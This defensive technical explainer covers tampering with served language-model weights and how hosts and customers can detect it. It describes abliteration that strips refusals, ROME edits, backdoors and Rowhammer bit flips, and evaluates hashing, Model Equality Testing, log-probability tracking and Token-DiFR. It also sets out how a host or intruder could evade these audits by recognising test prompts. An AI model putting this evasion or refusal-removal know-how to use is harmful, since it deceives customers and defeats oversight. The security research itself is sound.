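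The attacker can work remotely but generally needs network access to one of two small computers inside the server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a chip with its own processor that handles networking and some security tasks. The other is the baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain protections also have to be off. Scripps News, which carries the CNN story in full, reports that the researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in these management controllers in the summer of 2026, any of which could give an attacker access.

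A DPU can read and write a server's memory without going through the main processor, which makes networking faster. Security software on the main processor may not notice a write made through this direct memory access. Eclypsium's own post, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the attack as outside the view of traditional security controls. The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts each device to the parts of memory it is allowed to use.

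Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, which used an Nvidia platform. Its spokesperson told CNN that strong memory-access protections can block the attack path and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attacks work like earlier ones through direct memory access, but saw no reason to doubt the results. Both views can be right, because the attack works where a known defence is missing. The risk therefore depends on how many hosts leave that defence off. Writing about a different attack in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, Schneier (2026) reports that the IOMMU is off by default. If the IOMMU is among the protections Eclypsium had to disable, some servers may already lack the defence.

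NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs as a security layer that works independently of the host's own software. This separation helps defenders when an intruder controls the host, but hinders them when the intruder controls the DPU, because the host's security software can't easily inspect the chip. In an earlier talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, the Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated how to bypass the start-up protection of a BlueField 3 and attack the host's memory from the DPU.

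### Why the file still matches

Suppose a host hashes a weight file at 14:00, gets a match and loads the model. At 14:30 an intruder changes some of the weights in GPU memory. At 15:00 the host hashes the file again and gets another match, because the file hasn't changed, but customers have been getting answers from the altered copy for half an hour. A fresh attestation would match too, as it would have at NEAR AI. Restarting the server would restore the original weights and erase the evidence.

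Even one changed bit can matter. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, a number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and ten mantissa bits that form a whole number *m*. For ordinary values of *E*, the number is

(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*E* − 15</sup> × (1 + *m*/1024).

A weight of 0.01 has *E* = 8 (01000 in binary) and *m* = 287. Flipping the top exponent bit raises *E* by 16, to 24 (11000), so the weight grows by a factor of 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536, to about 655. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the same weight by less than 0.1%.

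A layer of a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With 5,120 inputs of about size 1 and weights of about size 0.01 with random signs, a typical sum is about 0.7. The altered weight alone adds or subtracts about 655, and this error affects every later layer. A four-bit copy of the model is less fragile because four bits can represent only 16 values. A bit flip in that copy does comparable damage only if it hits one of the scale factors by which the engine multiplies the four-bit values.

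### Bit flips on shared GPUs

An attacker can sometimes flip bits without any access to the data. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from the row next to it. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it for the first time on a discrete Nvidia GPU, an A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits they could flip.

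They then used four of these bits against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly after one flip in the top exponent bit and after one in the mantissa.

| Model | Before | After exponent flip | After mantissa flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
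| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would score 0.1%. After the exponent flip, no model scored higher. These are worst cases, because the researchers made 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, and reported the most damaging one. But they rarely needed all 50. With this flip, the average loss of accuracy passed 99% after eight attempts.

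The attack works only if the attacker's programs share the GPU with the victim's model and error-correcting memory is off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. It is off by default on the A6000 because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and, in Lin and colleagues' tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

The same method produced no flips on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory. Hosts mostly run large models on server cards like this one, which they often don't share between customers, so the 2025 result was a greater concern for businesses that rent out time on workstation cards. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also prevents this version of the attack by giving each GPU to a single customer.

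Later attacks have been much stronger. In spring 2026, GDDRHammer caused an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, about 64 times the earlier rate, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. It also used flips on the GPU to gain control of the host computer's memory, provided the IOMMU was off. An attacker with that control could write any weights they liked, instead of depending on which bits happened to flip. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, notes that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

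In August the Toronto group behind GPUHammer disclosed an attack that works even with error correction on. *GPUThor* (2026) reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and calls error correction an insecure defence, though it is still far better than nothing. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off. With it on, the researchers mostly got double errors, which the memory can detect, and only two triple errors that it changed to a wrong value. The attack also forced an A6000 to reset about every two hours, and the card reported itself as faulty within a day. A host would notice the resets, but its engineers might replace the card without investigating the cause.

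### Damage that shows and damage that does not

A chatbot with a weight 65,536 times too large would probably produce gibberish, and customers would complain quickly. The altered answers in Eclypsium's demonstration are harder to notice. There is no agreed probability of an invasion of Taiwan, so a reader has little to compare the model's answer with, and someone with chest pain may not know that the model's advice is wrong.

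An edit can change one subject and leave most others alone. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, tested an attack of this kind at the security company Stealthium. A malicious piece of Python code rewrote weights in GPU memory with a technique called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It adds the product of two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, to a matrix of weights *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *u* *v*<sup>T</sup>

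For an input *x*, the matrix's output changes by *u*(*v*<sup>T</sup>*x*). The list *v* makes *v*<sup>T</sup>*x* large when the model processes the target subject and close to zero otherwise, and *u* determines what the model produces instead. Abliteration makes the same kind of change, with *u* = −*r* and *v* = *W*<sup>T</sup>*r*, but it edits many matrices and affects refusals on every subject.

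Suppose a ROME edit affects one ordinary question in 10,000. A tester who sends 100 random questions has a 1% chance of sending an affected one, and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The tester would also have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

The same edit is easy to detect by comparing the weights directly, because it can slightly change most of the 26 million numbers in a square matrix with 5,120 rows. The backdoor that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted by changing 0.02% of a model's parameters also alters many weights. According to Help Net Security, the backdoor targets lookup memory that newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, use to retrieve learned information. This memory is part of the model's weights, and 0.02% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's weights would be about 150 million.

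### Checking weights while the model runs

**Periodic rehashing** checks the whole copy in memory against an earlier hash. The host hashes the weights in GPU memory just after loading a verified file, then again at intervals. It usually can't use the developer's published hash, because inference engines often split or rearrange the weights as they load them. Hashing the four-bit DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes about three minutes, so an hourly check would keep the hashing program running about 5% of the time. A check detects any change still present when the program reads that part of memory. An intruder who needs less than a minute could alter the weights after one check and restore them before the next. If the change lasts ten minutes, an hourly check has about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

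**Per-block checksums** make more frequent checks practical. A checksum is a short value computed from a block of data, usually with less computation than a cryptographic hash. An early scheme for models, RADAR (2021), sorts the weights into groups, reduces each group to a two-bit signature and recomputes the signatures while the model runs. If a signature is wrong, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, because a few missing weights usually do less harm than one enormous weight. In tests on an image classifier, it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 malicious bit flips and restored accuracy from below 1% to above 69%. In simulation, it added less than 1% to the running time. But two bits allow only four possible signatures, and RADAR's designers were mainly concerned with large errors, so an attacker might be able to make many small changes without changing the signatures.

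A full hash for each block removes that weakness but costs more. A host can reduce the cost by hashing a random 1% of the blocks at a time, which takes about two seconds for the same model. This works well against edits that touch many blocks. If 1,000 blocks have changed, one such check catches at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996%.

If only one block has changed, each check has a 1% chance of detecting it, so finding a single flipped bit would take about 100 checks on average. A ROME edit to one large matrix changes many blocks and would almost certainly show up in the first sample.

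Hashing is also getting faster. *Sentry* (2025) computes hashes on the GPU as a model loads, and a host could in principle use the same method again later. The sensor that Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe links each program that runs on the GPU to the Python code that started it. The company is working on a version that detects a change to the weights and records which code made it. That would help an investigator much more than a hash mismatch, which shows only that something changed. The evidence so far comes from the company's own laboratory. A compromised DPU might also write to memory without launching a GPU program, and the sensor would then have no launch to record.

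Error-correcting memory works continuously without staff attention, with a measured slowdown of 3% to 10% on the A6000. It protects only against bits flipped by accident or by an attack like Rowhammer. When software or a device writes a false weight in the normal way, the memory computes new correction bits to match it, so error correction would not have prevented Eclypsium's attack. The IOMMU is the more relevant defence.

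**Fixed test inputs with known outputs** take little compute, since a host can send a few dozen prompts an hour. They would catch an exponent flip that ruins the model or, like the five refused prompts, an abliterated copy. They can easily miss an edit that affects answers on only one subject. Comparing the probabilities behind each answer is more sensitive than comparing the text, but the probabilities vary slightly with the other requests a GPU is handling. The check has to tolerate that variation, and the effect of a small edit can fall within the tolerance. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, so a short set of prompts may never use the altered ones. Recomputing a sample of customers' real answers on a trusted machine avoids having to guess which subject an intruder chose.

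**Reloading from a verified file** removes an alteration whether or not anyone has noticed it. For this model, a daily reload would take each server at least three minutes, or 0.2% of its time. A host with several servers can reload them in turn without interrupting the service. Altered weights would then stay in memory for little more than a day at most, unless the intruder still had access and changed them again. The host should hash the old copy before discarding it, or it may never learn that the weights had been altered.

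All of these checks except error correction rely on software that an intruder may also be able to alter. With control of the DPU, Eclypsium could modify code in memory as well as data, according to Scripps News, so an attacker could change the hashing program to report a match every time. As with stored files, the host should compare the hashes on a separate machine. It also needs to protect the program that reads the GPU's memory, for example by running it inside a TEE and turning on the IOMMU before any model loads.

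## Model Equality Testing: comparing an endpoint with a reference model

All of these checks need access to the host's machines. A customer sees only the endpoint's answers and must use them to judge whether the expected model is still running. Comparing single answers doesn't help much, because a model picks its words partly at random and rarely writes the same long answer twice. The customer has to collect many answers and compare them statistically.

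*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample problem. A tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a reference model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights running on hardware the tester controls, or the endpoint itself at an earlier date, in which case the tester is checking for a change since then.

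### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *y*′<sub>*i*</sub>.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

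MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference *P*, *z* and *z*′ are answers from the endpoint *Q*, and E means the average. If *P* and *Q* are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues compare only answers to the same prompt and then average over the prompts.

Suppose the prompt is "The cat" and every answer has three tokens. The reference answers "sat down quietly" and "sat down again", and the endpoint answers "ran off quietly" and "ran off again". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. There are four ways to pair a reference answer with an endpoint answer. Two of these pairs match in one position and two in none, so the average is 0.5. The estimate is

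2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To check whether the estimate of 3 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sides. If one model produced all four answers, it doesn't matter which ones are labelled "endpoint". Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, and the other two ways give estimates of 0 and −3. (The true distance can't be negative, but an estimate from a few answers can.) The real grouping gives the highest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, which is no evidence of a difference. With four answers on each side, there would be 35 groupings, and the p-value could fall to 1/35, or about 3%, which is below the usual limit of 5%.

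The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes sir" half the time and "no madam" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "yes madam" and "no sir". The two models never give the same answer, but each word is equally common in its position for both, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect any difference between two models' answers need many more answers.

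### What the 2024 study found

The main experiments used 25 prompts, each a random 100-character extract from Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the models had to continue for up to 50 tokens. The tester collected ten continuations per prompt, or 250 from each of the two models being compared. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Median power was 77.4% across quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the output), but it varied greatly between models.

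| Model | Power against a 4-bit copy | Power against an 8-bit copy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 9B, the test detected an 8-bit copy no more often than it raised a false alarm. It always detected complete replacements, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

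The fine-tuning result is more relevant to tampering. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of Wikipedia text and another on 1,000 examples of computer code. After a single pass through the examples, tests with Wikipedia prompts detected the change more than half the time in both cases. Training on code had also altered the model's answers to Wikipedia prompts, so a tester doesn't always have to guess what an intruder changed.

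"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints in July and August 2024, run by nine hosts and serving four Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity's answers were unusually uniform, which either different sampling settings or different weights could explain equally well. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed, although he did the work at Stanford and did not share the results with any host before publication.

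### Newer audits

These results describe the services of 2024. *Real Money, Fake Models* later audited 24 endpoints that three resellers advertised as serving models from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. At 11 of them, the answers matched the fingerprint of a different model. The study also checked Model Equality Testing on endpoints whose true model was known. The test missed 18.67% of the substitutions and raised false alarms in 4.67% of the cases without a substitution.

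Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, replace long answers with simple choices, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. Models have lasting preferences even when someone asks them to choose at random. The tester sends five such prompts 50 times each, counts the choices and calculates a p-value for each prompt. A formula then combines the five values:

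*T* = average of tan[π(½ − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)], combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

This keeps uninformative prompts from masking a revealing one. If one prompt gives *p* = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, while a plain average would be 0.4.

Miao and colleagues tested every mismatched pair of 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and even the hardest pair gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents for a reusable reference. These were controlled experiments that replaced one whole model with another, so they don't show how often real resellers cheat or whether the test would detect a small edit to one model.

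*KBF* (2026) tests knowledge instead, using factual questions at the limit of what the genuine model can answer correctly. These include questions it reliably gets wrong, because a different model is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

### Watching an endpoint over time

An audit covers only the day of the test, so audits can easily miss a replacement that lasts 53 hours. Hourly checks would catch it, but running Model Equality Testing every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A cheaper method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some endpoints return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

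Log-probabilities give a tester much more information than the words alone. Suppose a change to the model lowers the probability that an answer starts with a certain word from 60% to 50%. A tester who sees only the words needs about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. A tester who sees the log-probabilities can see that word's value move from −0.51 to −0.69 in every answer, apart from some noise.

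Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token with its log-probabilities. They average each token's value over a batch of earlier requests and a batch of later ones, and compute

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>before</sup> − *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>after</sup>|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens and each *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is an average log-probability. Shuffling the requests shows whether *S* is larger than chance would make it.

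The experiments covered 290 altered versions of five small models. The method detected the smallest fine-tuning change, one training step on a single conversation, and the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. The method was worse at detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, a common technique that adds small matrices to a model. In the one model measured, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

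The same researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had authorised those changes. In one case, at the host Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, which suggests a new tokenizer. The method could therefore also expose an altered tokenizer file if the altered entry is among the most likely first tokens.

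Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the response have almost the same probability. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the engine picks tokens, to zero, so that the engine picks the most likely token. Most prompts then always get the same first token. On a tied prompt, tiny variations in the computation determine which token is picked, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and only one of the tokens still appears.

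The tester sends five tied prompts three times each. An unchanged model gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (½)<sup>3</sup> = ¼ for one prompt, and does so for all five prompts an average of once in 1,024 checks. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, the method scored 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing.

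About three quarters of the 131 endpoints searched had suitable prompts. In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion.

### Differences that are not tampering

A sensitive test also detects harmless differences. A GPU processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds its results, the order can change the total. In the 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. Different GPUs and inference engines add further variation. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own copies of two models to always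 pick the most likely token, and the services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched the local ones.

Testers can avoid some false alarms by choosing the right reference. A host that openly serves an 8-bit copy will look altered when compared with the full-precision model. For this reason, Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 also inserts the current date, but the hosts' token counts showed that they were not using that template. The researchers switched to the older template to avoid mistaking the missing date for a changed model.

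Another host's endpoint is a convenient but poor reference. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences between hosts that offer the same named model, and also within single hosts. Comparing an endpoint with its own past outputs avoids the differences that stay constant over time, but it won't detect a substitution made before monitoring began.

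Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run hourly, would average more than one false alarm a day. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when *S* exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Most of their 37 cases are therefore unlikely to be noise, but the rule probably missed many smaller changes.

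Changed settings can also make the test report a difference, and Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes do this for some models. These results aren't always false alarms, because a customer would want to know about a change such as a hidden system prompt.

### How a host or an intruder can evade the tests

Using the substitute for only some requests weakens a test very quickly. If a share *ε* of the answers comes from a substitute *S*, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εS*, and

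MMD(*P*, (1 − *ε*)*P* + *εS*) = *ε*<sup>2</sup> MMD(*P*, *S*).

When the substitute writes 20% of the answers, the distance falls to 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues tried this share with 8-bit copies of two large Llama models, and the test detected the copies only about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. Methods that estimate the substitute's share, such as those of *KBF* and Miao and colleagues, also work better with more requests. These methods assume that the share is the same for test prompts and ordinary ones.

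A host or intruder who recognises the test prompts can break that assumption by sending them to the genuine model. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to spot. A tester can make the prompts harder to recognise by drawing them from real customer traffic and changing them often, though this costs more. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses prompts that are hard to distinguish from normal use, but its method needs a local copy of the genuine model, and its experiments did not include an opponent who knew the method.

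Hosts can also withhold what a test needs by no longer returning log-probabilities or by refusing very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made the one-token check there more expensive. The researchers did not claim that OpenAI meant to block monitoring.

Unlike a dishonest host, an intruder may only want free use of an unrestricted model. In that case, they can send their own requests to it and leave the customers' service unchanged, so no customer's test would find anything.

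### Which tests would have caught the abliterated copy

The copy at Prime Intellect did answer customers. Its capability scores were unaffected, and it refused almost no requests. The experiments above used compressed, fine-tuned, pruned or swapped models, not abliterated ones, so we can only infer what each test would have found.

A simplified calculation shows how much the prompts matter. Take only the first token of each answer, and suppose it is either "I", which begins a refusal, or "Sure". On prompts that the original refuses 98% of the time and the copy 1% of the time, the MMD is

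2 × (0.98 − 0.01)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.88,

close to the maximum of 2. Now suppose that on a harmless prompt the edit shifts the probability of a first token by one percentage point. The MMD is then 2 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> = 0.0002, and the tester needs thousands of times as many answers to see it. The real shift on harmless prompts could be larger, but nobody outside the company has measured it.

The hourly probe, with five prompts that the original model usually refuses, would also detect a copy that handled only 20% of the requests, if the tester combined a day's results. The endpoint would answer about 26 of the 120 prompts, while the original alone would answer two or three.

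*Real Money, Fake Models* gives some evidence that the result depends on the prompts. It ran Model Equality Testing with several prompt sets on the same nine endpoints, three models at each of three resellers. The test flagged four endpoints with competition mathematics, six with graduate science questions, and six and seven with two sets of harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers with the mathematics and failed at all three with both sets of harmful requests.

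| Test | Prompts | Likely result for the abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Science questions and agent tasks | Missed |
| Knowledge test | Facts the model barely knows | Probably missed |
| Simple choices | Numbers, letters, colours | Uncertain |
| Model Equality Testing | Wikipedia extracts | Uncertain |
| Model Equality Testing | Requests the original refuses | Caught |
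| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | Probably caught |
| Tied first tokens | Short random inputs | Probably caught if the alarm rule is fast enough |

The knowledge test would probably have failed because abliteration leaves most facts intact. The two most sensitive methods would have had a better chance of detecting the change, even though their prompts are unrelated to refusals. Abliteration is a much bigger edit than one small training step, because removing one of 5,120 directions from a matrix typically changes it by about 1.4% of its size (1/√5,120), and abliteration does this to many matrices. But log-probability tracking would have worked only if the endpoint returned log-probabilities.

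The alarm rule matters as much as the sensitivity. The log-probability study compared each day's 24 requests with the previous day's. For a 53-hour replacement, the difference would have peaked about 24 hours after the swap, more than a day before the replacement ended. The study of tied tokens counted a change only if the endpoint had been stable for at least four days beforehand and stayed different for at least four days afterwards. That rule would have excluded a 53-hour replacement as a passing disturbance. It suited a survey of lasting changes, but a security alarm has to go off after the first few bad checks, even though this causes more false alarms.

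Customers should therefore test the behaviours they depend on, such as refusals, medical advice or secure code. The general methods are still worth running as well, because they may detect a backdoor or another edit that the customer did not think to test for. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking in this way, as a cheap first alarm that triggers a more thorough investigation.

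## Token-DiFR: recomputing served answers on a trusted machine

A host can check its own service more precisely than a customer can, because it knows each request, the settings and the weights it meant to use. It can keep a random sample of requests and answers, run them again on a separate machine that holds the approved weights, and measure how much the results differ. This check can detect weights altered in GPU memory, which a file hash or a start-up attestation would miss. But some customers will receive altered answers before it detects the change.

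In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) call their version of this check Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference). The trusted machine, or verifier, reads the request and the served answer together and works out, at each position, which token the approved model would have chosen after the text served so far. It doesn't write its own answer, because one harmless difference in an early word could change everything that followed.

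Checking an existing answer is also faster than generating one, because the GPU can process all the answer's tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. Rechecking 0.1% of answers would therefore add about 0.02% to 0.03% to a host's computing work. The larger expense is probably the separate machine, which needs enough memory for the whole model even if it checks only a few answers an hour.

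### Why identical models give different tokens

The main cause is again rounding, since the order in which a GPU adds numbers varies with the chip, the engine and the other requests it is handling. Some large models also send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and because each sub-network has limited capacity, the choice can depend on other customers' requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the engine always picked the most likely token.

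Engines can remove much of this variation with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else the GPU is doing. *Vosti* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang both offer batch-invariant modes and that DeepSeek uses such kernels to train its V4 model. *LLM-42* (2026) instead replays the generated tokens in fixed-size groups, so that the additions follow a consistent order, and corrects the text where the replay differs.

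If a service always gives identical results for the same input, the verifier can check whether its result equals the served one. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes a dispute procedure based on this check, in which independent parties rerun a contested answer and compare the outputs. Honest runs must match exactly, since otherwise a rounding difference could look like cheating. Exact matches are hard to achieve for a host that uses several kinds of GPU or engine, so most hosts need a check that tolerates small differences.

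### How a shared seed makes the choice repeatable

Engines usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a program that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. vLLM and many other engines use these to add Gumbel noise to each possible token *i*:

*g*<sub>*i*</sub> = −ln(−ln *u*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. The engine then picks the token with the largest value of

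ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>/*T* + *g*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability, and *T* is the temperature. This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise, and any remaining disagreement must come from the logits or the settings.

Multiplying by *T* doesn't change which token wins. The verifier can therefore measure how far the served token *s* fell short of the expected one:

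*δ* = max<sub>*i*</sub>(ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> + *T**g*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>*s*</sub> + *T**g*<sub>*s*</sub>).

Suppose that *T* is 1 and only three tokens are possible.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| now | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| slowly | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The verifier expects "now", so *δ* is 0 if the host served "now", 0.3 if it served "home", and 2.4 if it served "slowly". Rounding might shift a logit by a hundredth, which can swap two tokens that are almost tied but could not move "slowly" into first place. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens, capping very large values so that one outlier doesn't dominate.

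Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens typically matched exactly when the host and verifier ran the same model with the same seed. Where tokens differed, usually only two or three alternatives were plausible, which leaves an intruder little room to alter the text unnoticed. A simpler check, cross-entropy, needs no seed and measures how improbable the served tokens are on average. The researchers defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized copy until its average matched the original's, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

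### What the experiments found

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which each answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. To measure how much honest answers vary, Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered models on two types of Nvidia server GPU, using one or four GPUs at a time. They then tested four changes separately: compressing the weights to four bits, storing the engine's intermediate results for earlier tokens (its KV cache) in eight bits, using the wrong seed, and raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

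The table shows how well Token-DiFR separated altered from honest output for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
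| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These scores average over all possible alarm thresholds. With false alarms limited to 1% of checks, the score for four-bit weights at 300 tokens fell from 0.999 to 0.977, and the score for the eight-bit cache at 3,000 tokens fell from 0.998 to 0.930. The method needs many tokens because even the four-bit copy chose the expected token 93% of the time, and a matching token is no evidence of a change.

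The small temperature change was hard to detect because honest runs on different GPUs varied too much. When the verifier used the same GPU type, engine and layout as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Another honest setup that ran the model through Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as the eight-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. A host should ideally give the verifier the same engine and chips as its servers, even though a flaw in the engine could then affect both.

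Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one test, the engine chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely candidates, regardless of which was more likely. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average of *δ* did not reveal this fault, but counting only the most extreme values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The Token-DiFR paper also reports a November 2025 test of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, run from the outside. The test collected about 500,000 tokens from each host at temperature zero, which removes the random noise and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the eight-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Anyone with the published weights can run this test,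 but a dishonest host or an intruder could evade it by serving the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

### What an abliterated copy would look like

Karvonen and colleagues did not test abliterated or fine-tuned models, so what follows is an estimate for a replacement like the one at Prime Intellect. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" 98% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. At temperature 1, the logits of these tokens differ by ln(0.98/0.01) ≈ 4.6. If the replacement begins with "Sure", *δ* will be about 4.6 on average. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one token in 100,000 had a *δ* above about 4.5, not counting tokens that the engine's filters for unlikely words had excluded.

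The rest of the answer may look much more normal. The verifier runs the original model on the text as served, and once the answer has begun with "Sure", that model may choose many of the same words that follow. A single *δ* of 4.6 adds only 0.009 to the average over 500 tokens. A host that wants to detect lost refusals should therefore check the largest values in each answer as well as the average.

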